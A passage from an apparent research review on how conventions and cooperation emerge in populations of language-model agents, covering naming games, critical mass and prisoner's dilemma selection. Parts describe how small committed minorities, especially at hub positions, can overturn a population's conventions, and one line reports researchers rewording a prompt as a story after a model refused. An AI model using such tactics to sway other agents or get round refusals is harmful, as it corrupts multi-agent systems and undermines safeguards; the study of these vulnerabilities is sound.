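dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

*xₖ* is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The first term removes agents from state *k* when they play, since playing rewrites their memory. The second adds agents whose latest interaction puts them in state *k*. Shares change only because agents update their memories, whereas in the replicator equation more successful agents replace less successful ones.

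The equation is deterministic, so the same starting point always leads to the same result. All agents start with empty memories, which explains why large populations running on one model keep choosing the same word. In small populations, a few early matches that happen by chance can send the group toward a different word.

Flint and colleagues also used the equation to check whether each consensus is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. In some cases, only consensus on the favoured word was stable. In others, consensus on either word was stable, and the starting point determined which one the population reached. For Llama with *less* and *more*, neither was stable, which fits its failure to agree. A large enough group of agents that never change their word can still overturn a convention that is stable against small disturbances, as Ashery and colleagues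 found.

### When chance decides

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied a version without rewards, in which one agent names an object, another hears the name, and only the listener updates its memory. In the main tests, the names were meaningless five-letter strings. Populations of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 agents moved towards a single name even without rewards.

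Tanaka explains this with a simple model in which a listener shifts its beliefs part of the way towards whatever it hears. Suppose a listener is equally likely to say *Dog* or *Cat*, and each message shifts it a fifth of the way. After hearing *Cat* once, its chance of saying *Cat* is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%, so the next listener is more likely to hear *Cat* too. Agents treat each other's random choices as evidence, and enough of these choices can lead the whole population to settle on one word. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a population by luck.

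A small bias changes the odds, and it matters more in larger populations. If *h* is the strength of the bias and *α* is the fraction of the way that a listener moves, the favoured name wins with a probability of roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

When *α* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.01, the bias raises a 50% chance of saying *Cat* to only 50.25%. By this formula, *Cat* still wins about 60% of the time with 8 agents, 98% with 80, and almost 100% with 800. Each message moves a large population's average only slightly, so random shifts tend to cancel out, while the bias consistently favors *Cat*. Tanaka's GPT-4o experiments fit this pattern. With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run, and with 800 it was consistently *Cat*.

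This agrees with Flint and colleagues' finding about size, but Tanaka's formula assumes a constant bias. In the Q and M game, the bias towards M was undetectable on the first move and appeared only after agents had built up a history. A researcher who estimated *h* from first moves alone would have wrongly expected Q and M to be equally likely to win.

How the time to agreement changes with population size may help distinguish drift from other processes. In Tanaka's tests, with 2 to 32 agents, the number of interactions needed grew roughly with the square of the population. Because each round has more interactions in a larger population, doubling the population roughly doubled the number of rounds. In the game with rewards, Ashery and colleagues found that larger populations needed about as many rounds as smaller ones. But the two games also differ in the names available, the memory length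 and which agents update, so rewards may not explain the difference.

### Missed agreements and unexpected adoptions

In the classical naming game, the agents are simple programs that follow a fixed rule instead of language models. Each agent keeps a list of words. When two agents meet, the speaker says a word from its list. If the listener has that word too, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds the word to its list.

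In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) let a language model make the listener's decision. If the model answered yes, both agents kept only the spoken word. If it answered no, the listener kept its list and added the word if it was new. The model could therefore depart from the classical rule in two ways. In a missed agreement, the word is already on the listener's list but the model answers no, so neither agent shortens its list. In an unexpected adoption, the word isn't on the listener's list but the model answers yes, so the listener drops all its earlier words.

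Let *π* be the chance of a yes for a known word and *φ* the chance of a yes for an unknown one. In the classical game, *π* = 1 and *φ* = 0. For a very large population with two competing words, the researchers showed that one word pulls ahead if

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

The classical game scores 2. Missed agreements lower the score by reducing *π*, and unexpected adoptions lower it by raising *φ*.

The three models tested, in populations of up to 150 agents, behaved differently. Mistral 7B stayed close to the classical rule at every temperature. Llama 3.1 8B adopted many unknown words at high temperatures, and its populations took about four times as long to agree at the highest temperature as at the lowest. Phi-3 14B rarely adopted an unknown word but often rejected words it already knew. At the highest temperature it accepted only about 30% of known words, for a score of about −0.1, yet its populations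 still agreed. The formula therefore doesn't give a reliable cutoff for groups of this size, where chance can break a tie.

Phi-3 was slowest at the lowest temperature, even though it missed fewer agreements there. Its agents built up lists averaging over 30 words and spent much of their effort clearing them.

The prompt makes these figures hard to interpret. It contained the listener's word list and the question "Do we add w to the list?", where *w* was the spoken word. Answering no is sensible if the word is already on the list, but the experiment counted it as a missed agreement. Some of the differences between models may reflect how they read this question. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could shift the rates, but they did not test any.

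### Design choices that change the result

Prompt wording and layout can determine whether a convention forms. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, Phi-3 mini formed one in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table. Llama 3.1 8B went from never forming a convention to always forming one when its persona was self-interested.

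The order of the names matters too. Bin Tareaf first gave every agent the same list in the same order, and five models matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the same models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree, so the shared order had hidden a real process of coordination. The program had also replaced unreadable answers with the first name on the list, which could have produced false matches.

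The names may bias the population toward one outcome, as the letter A did. Real words carry associations from training, which is useful for studying social bias but not for studying coordination alone. Meaningless strings reduce this problem, though a model may still prefer some of them.

A longer memory can make agreement harder. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on networks where each could meet only three others. On networks without tight clusters, pairs eventually matched 99.6% of the time if agents remembered two interactions, but only 85.2% if they remembered ten, because older memories kept outdated names in circulation.

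A high match rate doesn't prove that the whole population agrees. On networks with tight clusters, pairs matched about 90% of the time while several names survived in different neighbourhoods. Limiting who meets whom can also change which name wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the probability tables from the group-size study to simulate up to 100,000 agents. With 10,000 GPT-4o agents, *she* won every run when anyone could meet anyone, but *he* won 95% of runs when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

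In *SIGN* (Zhang and Woisetschläger, 2026), a fixed format for stating names roughly doubled agreement among Phi-3 Mini agents, from about 30% to 60%, when the groups compared had equal memory. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 5.8 times, overstates the effect of the format because it compares agents that had both the format and a memory with agents that had neither. The study ran each condition only three times.

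### Baselines to run first

A few cheap tests help to show what a result means:

- **First moves.** Ask the model to choose with an empty memory, thousands of times. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used 2,000 prompts to check that their ten letters were about equally popular. Even 10,000 trials with two names leave a margin of error of about one percentage point, four times the bias in the *Cat* example above, so "no detectable bias" does not mean no bias.
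- **Swapped histories.** Give the model pairs of histories that differ only in which name is which, as in the table of Q and M. This can reveal a bias that first moves do not.
- **Comprehension.** Ask about the rules, past choices and payoffs. The models that Flint and colleagues used nearly always answered more than 80% of such questions correctly, and were worst at counting how often a player had chosen a word.
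- **Simple programs.** Agents choosing at random among ten names match one time in ten. The classical naming game took a median of 2,076 interactions in Bin Tareaf's set-up, much longer than the language models. Another useful comparison is a program that picks whatever its recent partners said most often, which predicted Gemini's choices well in the network study.
- **Reversed payoffs.** Critics have objected that models may be reproducing naming experiments from their training text. Bin Tareaf therefore included a version that rewards mismatches. Agents that still converge in such a game are not responding to the payoffs.

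With 40 runs, a researcher can detect a strong favourite among the names but not a slight one. If a name wins 20 of the 40, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

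## Measuring whose convention wins and how many agents can overturn it

When every agent runs on the same model, a word becomes the convention by chance or because the model favours it. In a mixed population, some models may also influence the others. Researchers measure this influence by giving each model a different word and recording which one the whole population adopts. To measure how stable an established convention is, they add agents that never use it and count how many are needed to change the other agents' choice.

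### Giving each model its own label

Minegishi and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment with seven families of models: Claude 5 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemma 4 and Gemini from Google, and Qwen 2.5 and 3.5 from Alibaba. They used a large, a medium and a small model from each family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, with eight agents each. They first filled all 20 memory slots of every agent with its model's own label, a meaningless string such as *fmhja*. In each interaction, one agent said a label and a randomly chosen listener stored it in place of its oldest memory. The prompt included no reward and no instruction to agree.

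Each family played 108 trials, six for each of 18 ways of assigning labels to models. Rotating the labels is necessary because a model may be biased toward one meaningless string over another, and without rotation that bias would look like influence.

In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's label least often. Gemma 4 31B's label won 78% of its family's trials, compared with 33% expected by chance. All the agents first began to mix the three labels, and the population then moved towards one of them, rather than the strongest model's agents simply holding out until the others gave in. In the three families with public weights, the smallest model's label still won 7 to 9% of trials, so one or two runs can easily point to the wrong model.

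The researchers also put 12 agents of a larger model against 12 of a smaller one, with two labels and a memory of only six:

| Larger model | Smaller model | Trials won by the larger model's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 of 48 (81%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 40 of 48 (83%) |

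With 48 trials, the margin of error around 67% is about 13 percentage points, so the lower figures show an advantage but not its exact size. For Qwen 2.5, the advantage also depended on memory length. The 32B model beat the 14B model in 56% of trials when agents remembered six labels, and in 92% when they remembered 40. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-5-mini did not grow with memory length.

What makes a model influential is less clear. Within a family, larger models also score higher on benchmarks, so these trials can't separate size from ability. A further test mixed three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%, which the researchers don't consider a clear win for any model. Gemma 4 31B scores 85% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69%. If benchmark ability decided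 the outcome, Gemma should have beaten Qwen 2.5 easily. This suggests that size, or something that comes with it, matters more, but the test covered only one mix of three models.

### When no model's convention wins

Some mixed populations never agree. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) tested groups of ten agents under several rules for who talks to whom. A group that mixed two Qwen models with Yi and TinyLlama never reached full agreement under any of the rules, even when its agents had memories. Under one of those rules, all-Yi groups reached agreement in all 18 settings and all-TinyLlama groups in 17 of 18. Qwen agents could reach agreement with TinyLlama agents but not with Yi agents, which could not have been predicted from the single-model results. An experiment on influence should therefore report how many runs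 ended without a winner. Minegishi and colleagues counted such runs as a loss for every model, and had almost none.

The agents' share of a group can matter as much as which models they use. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied people and AI agents describing things together, and varied the agents' share of the group from none to 75%. At 12.5%, the agents helped the people agree with each other, and agreement was 8% stronger than in all-human groups. At 75%, the people adapted to the agents. In between, neither side fully adapted to the other and agreement suffered. Researchers who tested only one of these shares could have concluded that agents follow people, that people follow agents, or that mixing the two weakens agreement.

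### An equation with a strength for each model

Minegishi and colleagues explain their results with a version of the replicator equation in which labels take the place of types of agent. Let *xₖ* be the share of label *k* in what the population says, and *wₖ* the strength of the model that started with it. Then

dxₖ/dt = xₖ × (wₖxₖ − F), where F = Σₗ wₗxₗ²

A label's growth rate is its strength times its share, minus *F*, the population average of that product. So a label spreads faster the more common it already is, and faster still if a strong model introduced it. One unit of time is roughly the time needed to replace an agent's whole memory, or 20 rounds for a memory of 20.

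The strength also describes how one agent behaves. An agent with a strength of 0 says each label as often as it appears in its memory, and an agent with a higher strength exaggerates the majority. If 60% of the memory is one label, an agent with a strength of 2.52 says that label 72% of the time, and one with a strength of 3.44 says it 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at following patterns in their prompts. Agents that run on larger models therefore keep repeating their own label for longer while other labels enter their memories, so other agents hear it more.

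For Gemma 4, the fitted strengths are 3.44 for the 31B model, 3.19 for the 26B model and 2.52 for E4B, the smallest. Suppose each label starts with a third of the population. Strength times share is then 1.147, 1.063 and 0.840, and the average is 1.017. Each label's growth rate is its strength times share minus the average, or about +0.13, +0.05 and −0.18. E4B's label shrinks from the start. The 26B model's label grows at first, until the 31B model's label is common enough to push the average above the 26B label's strength times share.

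With only the largest and smallest models, the two labels are in balance when 2.52 × *y* = 3.44 × (1 − *y*), where *y* is the share of the smaller model's label, so *y* = 3.44 / 5.96, or about 58%. The smaller model's label grows only above that share, while the larger model's label grows above a share of just over 42%. Minegishi and colleagues always started from equal shares, so these thresholds are calculated from the equation, not measured. Running populations of 24 agents, with 12 to 18 of them on the smaller model, would test the thresholds.

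The equation fits only loosely. Its predictions of how the shares would change in one round had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured changes for Gemma, so it accounts for about 42% of the variation there. The correlations for the two Qwen families were 0.55 and 0.57. The researchers also estimated the strengths from the same runs they then explained, so they have shown that the account is consistent but not that it can forecast a new population. The equation also leaves out chance, so from equal shares it always predicts that the largest model will win.

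Tying a label's strength to the model that started with it has a deeper problem. Once the 31B agents have picked up the small model's label, they repeat it as insistently as they repeated their own. The researchers think this is why the smallest models sometimes win. A version in which a label's strength depends on the agent using it described those trials better, but it makes all labels equally strong, so it can't predict which one will win.

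### Measuring critical mass

A committed agent always uses one convention, whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention. To measure it, a researcher starts with a population in which some agents are programs that always say word B, and the rest use word A and remember only A. After a fixed time, the researcher checks whether the rest have switched to B. The researcher repeats the test with larger and smaller committed groups to find the smallest that succeeds, then repeats the whole procedure with A and B swapped.

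The best-known result comes from an experiment with people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 participants in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs tried to give a pictured face the same name, earning money if they matched and losing some if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to promote a different one.

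In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the attempt failed, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. The highest share of confederates that failed was 21%. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The jump is sudden because converts recruit more converts. Centola and colleagues model each person as choosing the name that has been most common among recent partners. Suppose 25% of a group is committed to B and everyone else still says A. A person who remembers five partners will, by chance, have heard B from most of them about 10% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a person who remembers twelve. Anyone who switches also says B to others for a while, which makes further switches more likely. Below the critical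 mass, converts return to A faster than they convert others.

Longer memories raise the threshold. A memory of about twelve partners fitted the participants' choices best, and with that memory the model predicts a critical mass of 24.3% for a large population. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal constant.

### Why language models give such different thresholds

Ashery and colleagues found critical masses ranging from 2% in Llama 3 70B to 67%, a majority, in Llama 2 70B. Much of the spread comes from the collective bias described earlier. Overturning the strong convention, the one a population tends to choose, takes more committed agents than overturning the weak one. Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned their weak convention without any committed agents.

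Part of the spread may come from differences in the set-up. The Llama 3 70B test used 48 agents with a memory of three interactions, while the other models' tests used 24 agents with a memory of five. By Centola and colleagues' reasoning, the shorter memory alone should lower the threshold. One agent is also about 2% of 48, so 2% was the smallest nonzero critical mass the Llama 3 70B test could detect.

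Match rates can mislead here too. Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned once 95% of recent interactions were matches, but with one committed agent among 48, about 96% of interactions match even if no other agent has switched. They also recorded which word the agents used, which shows whether the convention changed.

In Bin Tareaf's experiments with small open models, which tested shares from 10% to 40%, the critical mass was the smallest share of agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. It was 20% for Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B, and 30% or 40% for five other models. The conventions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B survived every test. None of the results fell within the 21% to 25% range seen in people, but one agent in a population of 24 is about 4 percentage points. The models with a critical mass of 20% may therefore not differ from people, though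 those that needed 40% probably do.

Thresholds differ widely outside the laboratory too. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 30 to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership and 0.3% for changes in English and Spanish usage. One explanation it offers for the very low figures is that people may be slow to give up alternatives. Iacopini and colleagues changed the classical naming game so that agents that agree on a word sometimes fail to delete their other words, and simulated it on the recorded contacts of 327 people at a French high school. A single committed agent usually converted everybody when deletion succeeded about a third of the time, but remained alone when deletion always succeeded.

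Reluctance to change can help the minority because a reluctant agent that has heard the new word also keeps it after its next conversation with the majority, which gives the word time to spread. More reluctance does not always help. When 3% of agents were committed and agents deleted words even less often, both words remained in use. Language models may also differ in this reluctance, since the Phi-3 14B agents that De Nobili and colleagues tested often failed to settle on words they already knew.

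### Whether the change lasts

The committed agents may leave after they have won. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested what happens then, using opinions instead of names. At each step, one agent saw what all the others currently supported and chose between two opinions. It had no memory and earned nothing for agreeing. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described nearly all the choices:

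P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

*P* is the probability of choosing the first opinion. The balance of opinion, *m*, runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to +1, when everyone supports the first. The number *β* measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own leaning. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1. In an evenly divided population, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If everyone else supports the second, it picks the first only 3% of the time. This population would drift towards the first opinion from an even start, but stay with the second if it began there. With a much larger *h*, the agents' own leaning would lead them to the first opinion from any starting point. The researchers found that agreement on the less favoured opinion could persist for more than 60%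 of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT.

The same two numbers predict whether a takeover will outlast the agents that caused it. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma 3 27B agents that were choosing between gender self-identification and biological sex classification. The ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. Even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect when the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy. A critical-mass experiment should therefore continue for some time after the stubborn agents leave.

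A study also has to state what its percentages refer to. De Marzo and colleagues divide the number of stubborn agents by the number of ordinary ones, so 35 stubborn agents added to 50 ordinary ones count as 70%. Most naming-game studies divide by the whole population, which gives 35 / 85, or 41%.

### Where the committed agents are in a network

In all of these experiments with AI agents, any agent could meet or observe any other. Passaro and colleagues instead measured critical mass on networks, with 10,000 simulated agents that followed the probability tables of Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Phi-4. For each of eleven word pairs, they started with all agents agreeing on one word and committed some of them to the other. They ran each test 200 times and searched, to within one percentage point, for the smallest committed share that succeeded in at least half of the runs.

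On a network where a few agents, called hubs, had many more links than the rest, the committed agents' position made a great difference:

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass |
|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 3% |
| Chosen at random | 16% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% |

This order held for every model and word pair, apart from some ties. On a network where the agents had more similar numbers of links, the medians were closer together, at 6%, 13% and 15%.

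Hubs have this effect largely because they talk more. In the simulation, an agent with ten times as many links takes part in ten times as many interactions. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they accounted for 2.5% × 55 / 8.6 = 16% of all turns, which equals the threshold for agents chosen at random. Poorly connected agents with just over four links each account for about 17% of turns when they make up 35% of the population. By this rough calculation, committed agents need about a sixth of all turns to overturn a convention, wherever they are in the network. The calculation works only for the medians, and individual models and word pairs vary a great deal.

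A deployed system could have such hubs, for example if one agent hands out tasks to hundreds of others. A security test with randomly chosen committed agents would then greatly overestimate how many an attacker needs.

Passaro and colleagues also compared a population where anyone can meet anyone with one where each agent has four fixed neighbours. The committed agents in this comparison were chosen at random, and the figures are medians over the word pairs:

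| Model | Convention to overturn | Anyone can meet anyone | Four fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Conventions were usually easier to overturn when agents had only a few neighbours. For Phi-4, the threshold fell by more than half. But Llama's strong conventions became harder to overturn, so there is no standard correction for results from populations without a network.

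The medians leave out 15 cases in which Llama populations abandoned *her* or *short* with no committed agents. Including these would make Llama's weak conventions look even weaker. In seven other cases, all with committed agents in the least connected positions, the committed agents overturned the convention only when they made up the entire population.

These simulations share the limits of the probability tables described earlier, including the restriction to two words. Passaro and colleagues note that with more than two words, attackers may have easier, indirect routes from one convention to another. All four models are also old, and every population ran on a single model, as did those of Ashery, Bin Tareaf and De Marzo. None of these studies measured how many committed agents it takes to tip a mixed population, such as one that is half Claude and half Qwen agents. If the results on influence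 carry over, that number would depend on which model the committed agents have to win over first.

### One threshold, two meanings

The critical mass of a convention is how large a minority must be to change it, so it also measures how well the convention resists attack. If the threshold is 30%, an attacker who controls 20% of the agents will fail, and so will a group of 20% trying to replace a harmful convention with a better one. The experiment treats both groups alike because it records only that some agents never switch. A designer who raises the threshold to keep attackers out also makes harmful conventions harder to replace.

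The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention can differ greatly between the two directions of a word pair. In Llama populations where anyone could meet anyone, a strong convention typically withstood committed groups of up to about 24% of the population, while a weak one fell to 0.2%, or 20 agents in 10,000. If the strong convention is the safer one, the population is hard to corrupt and easy to repair. If the weak one is safer, 20 agents can do damage that would take about 2,400 to undo. Averaging the two thresholds to about 12% would hide this difference.

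## Measuring cooperation between pairs and whether it survives selection

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can disappear even from a population in which everyone cooperates, because each agent earns more by defecting. This differs from a convention, which an agent loses nothing by following when everyone else does. To test whether cooperation lasts, researchers measure how each pair of strategies does in repeated play, then simulate which strategies spread when agents copy the successful ones.

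### Building a payoff table

A payoff table lists each strategy's average payoff per round in a repeated game against every other strategy and against its own kind. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this with strategies written by language models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described strategies in words, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into programs. Every pair of programs then played 1,000 rounds. The payoffs were the usual ones in research on the repeated game: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

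With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's strategies earned these points per round:

| First strategy | Second strategy | First strategy's payoff | Second strategy's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.81 | 3.62 |
| Aggressive | Cooperative | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.64 |
| Aggressive | Neutral | 2.26 | 1.55 | 3.81 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
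| Cooperative | Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 5.98 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 5.98 |

Aggressive strategies beat cooperative ones by 2.09 points to 1.55, but a cooperative strategy would have earned 3.00 against the same opponent. The pair's joint payoff was 3.64, compared with 6.00 for two cooperative strategies. Cooperative strategies cooperated in nearly all rounds with each other, but in only 37% of rounds with aggressive strategies, because they retaliated.

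A cooperation rate does not determine the payoffs either. If two players cooperate in the same half of the rounds, they each average (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points. If they take turns cooperating, they each average (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5. Studies should therefore report the cooperation rate, each player's payoff and the joint payoff.

The entries in a payoff table are estimates from a limited number of matches. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) resampled its table 2,000 times to check how often the population would still move in roughly the same direction. This check matters most when two entries are nearly equal, because a small error can reverse the prediction.

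### When the threat of defection can sustain cooperation

Suppose two players both cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. After each round, another follows with probability *w*. A player who defects gains 2 points at once, getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 points in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. Defecting therefore does not pay if the players can expect at least one more round. The expected number of later rounds is *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w* / (1 − *w*), so the condition is

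w / (1 − w) ≥ 1, which means w ≥ 1/2

The answer is the same for the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, because a defector gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in each later round.

Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of *w*. The threat also fails if both players know which round is the last. They will both defect in that round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

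In a population, a cooperative strategy also has to survive meetings with agents that never cooperate. In the earlier example with ten rounds per match, tit-for-tat spread among constant defectors once it exceeded one ninth of the population. The same holds if ten is only the expected number of rounds, and the threshold for other lengths is easy to derive. With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 and *n* expected rounds, tit-for-tat earns *n* − 2 points more than a defector would against a tit-for-tat player, and 1 point less against a defector. If *x* is tit-for-tat's share of the population, it spreads when

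(n − 2)x > 1 − x, which means x > 1 / (n − 1)

With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the advantage is 2*n* − 4 and the threshold is 1 / (2*n* − 3).

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Expected rounds | Share tit-for-tat needs (payoffs 2, 0, 3, 1) | Share tit-for-tat needs (payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11% | 6% |
| 25% | 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | Cannot spread | Cannot spread |
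| 75% | 1.3 | Cannot spread | Cannot spread |

### Selection in a small population

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance averages out. For populations of 12 agents, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a model from genetics:

1. Every agent plays every other agent and adds up its payoffs.
2. The program picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff.
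3. The copy replaces a random agent.
4. The program repeats these steps until all agents are of one type.

Suppose four of the 12 agents are aggressive and earn 2 points per round, while the other eight earn 3. The next copy has an 8 / (8 + 24) = 25% chance of being aggressive, but the agent it replaces has a 33% chance. The aggressive group therefore tends to shrink, though it can still take over by chance. If payoffs made no difference, each type's probability of taking over would equal its starting share, which gives a baseline for judging results.

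In other studies, each agent compares itself with a random other agent and copies it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βg)), where *g* is how much more the other agent earned and *β* is the strength of selection. If *g* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the probability is 62%. Multiplying all payoffs by ten raises the probability to 99%. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that the replicator equation would predict the same path for both sets of payoffs.

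In the Moran process above, multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't affect selection, but adding a positive constant to them weakens it. For example, adding 10 to payoffs of 2 and 3 gives 12 and 13, which are closer in proportion. Two studies of the same game can therefore get different results if they use different copying rules.

### Whether aggressive strategies take over

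Willis and colleagues ran each Moran process 100 times. Each agent kept the same attitude throughout and played each match with a strategy picked at random from that attitude's set. When the 12 agents started with four of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, compared with 33% expected by chance. When eight started out aggressive, the figures were 66% and 36%, compared with 67% expected by chance.

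GPT-4o's 66% follows from its payoff table. With eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, an aggressive agent earns 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.4 points per round across its 11 opponents. A cooperative agent earns 8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.4. Neither has an advantage at the start, so chance largely determines whether the population becomes aggressive or cooperative.

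The prompt also affected how many points aggressive strategies earned. When GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones cooperated more and so earned 2.57 points against cooperative opponents instead of 2.09. Another prompt replaced the game with a story, such as a trade negotiation. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for academics who could hide findings from a colleague, so the researchers used a story about commercial engineering instead.

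Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows the percentage of runs with the simplest prompt in which aggressive agents took over. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model | Equal start | Aggressive majority | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 16% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 15% | 41% |
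| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 20% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 31% | 63% |
| *Expected by chance* | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

Without noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6's populations were the most likely to escape an aggressive majority. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.00 against each other, while its cooperative strategies earned 1.89 against them, so even a lone cooperative agent would do better than the majority. With GPT-4o, the aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against each other and the cooperative ones earned 1.55 against them, so a lone cooperative agent would do worse. Comparing these two payoffs is a quick test of whether cooperation can start from a very small minority.

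Noise usually made aggressive takeovers more common. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because noise hides deliberate defections among accidental ones. But noise also moved most results closer to what chance alone would produce, which suggests that it mainly weakened selection. With noise, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies still earned less than its cooperative ones, but the gap against cooperative opponents shrank from 0.91 to 0.45 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the story prompt was a clear exception. Its aggressive agents won 40% of noisy runs from an equal start and 77% from a majority, both above chance.

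Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. The table supports this only weakly, since Google's two models differ and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembles the newer Claude and GPT models. Each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so differences in coding ability may have affected the results.

The number of runs is also unclear, because the paper reports 500 per condition but its total of 4,800 runs across 48 conditions implies 100. Either way, all runs with a given model and prompt reused the same 25 strategies per attitude, so extra runs cannot show whether another 25 strategies would behave the same way. Neither study mixed strategies from different models in one population.

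### Tournaments between models and classic programs

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) did mix models, and had them choose every move instead of writing a program in advance. Most of the tournaments had 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic programs, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. The models knew the chance that a match would end after each round.

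Selection took place after each phase of a tournament, in which every agent played every other. The researchers divided each type's score per move by the average across types, squared the result and multiplied it by the type's number of agents. They then rounded to whole agents and adjusted the total back to 24. A Moran process replaces one agent at a time, whereas this rule can change much of the population at once. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which each started with two agents:

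| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rate | Gemini agents in phase 5 | GPT-4o-mini agents in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

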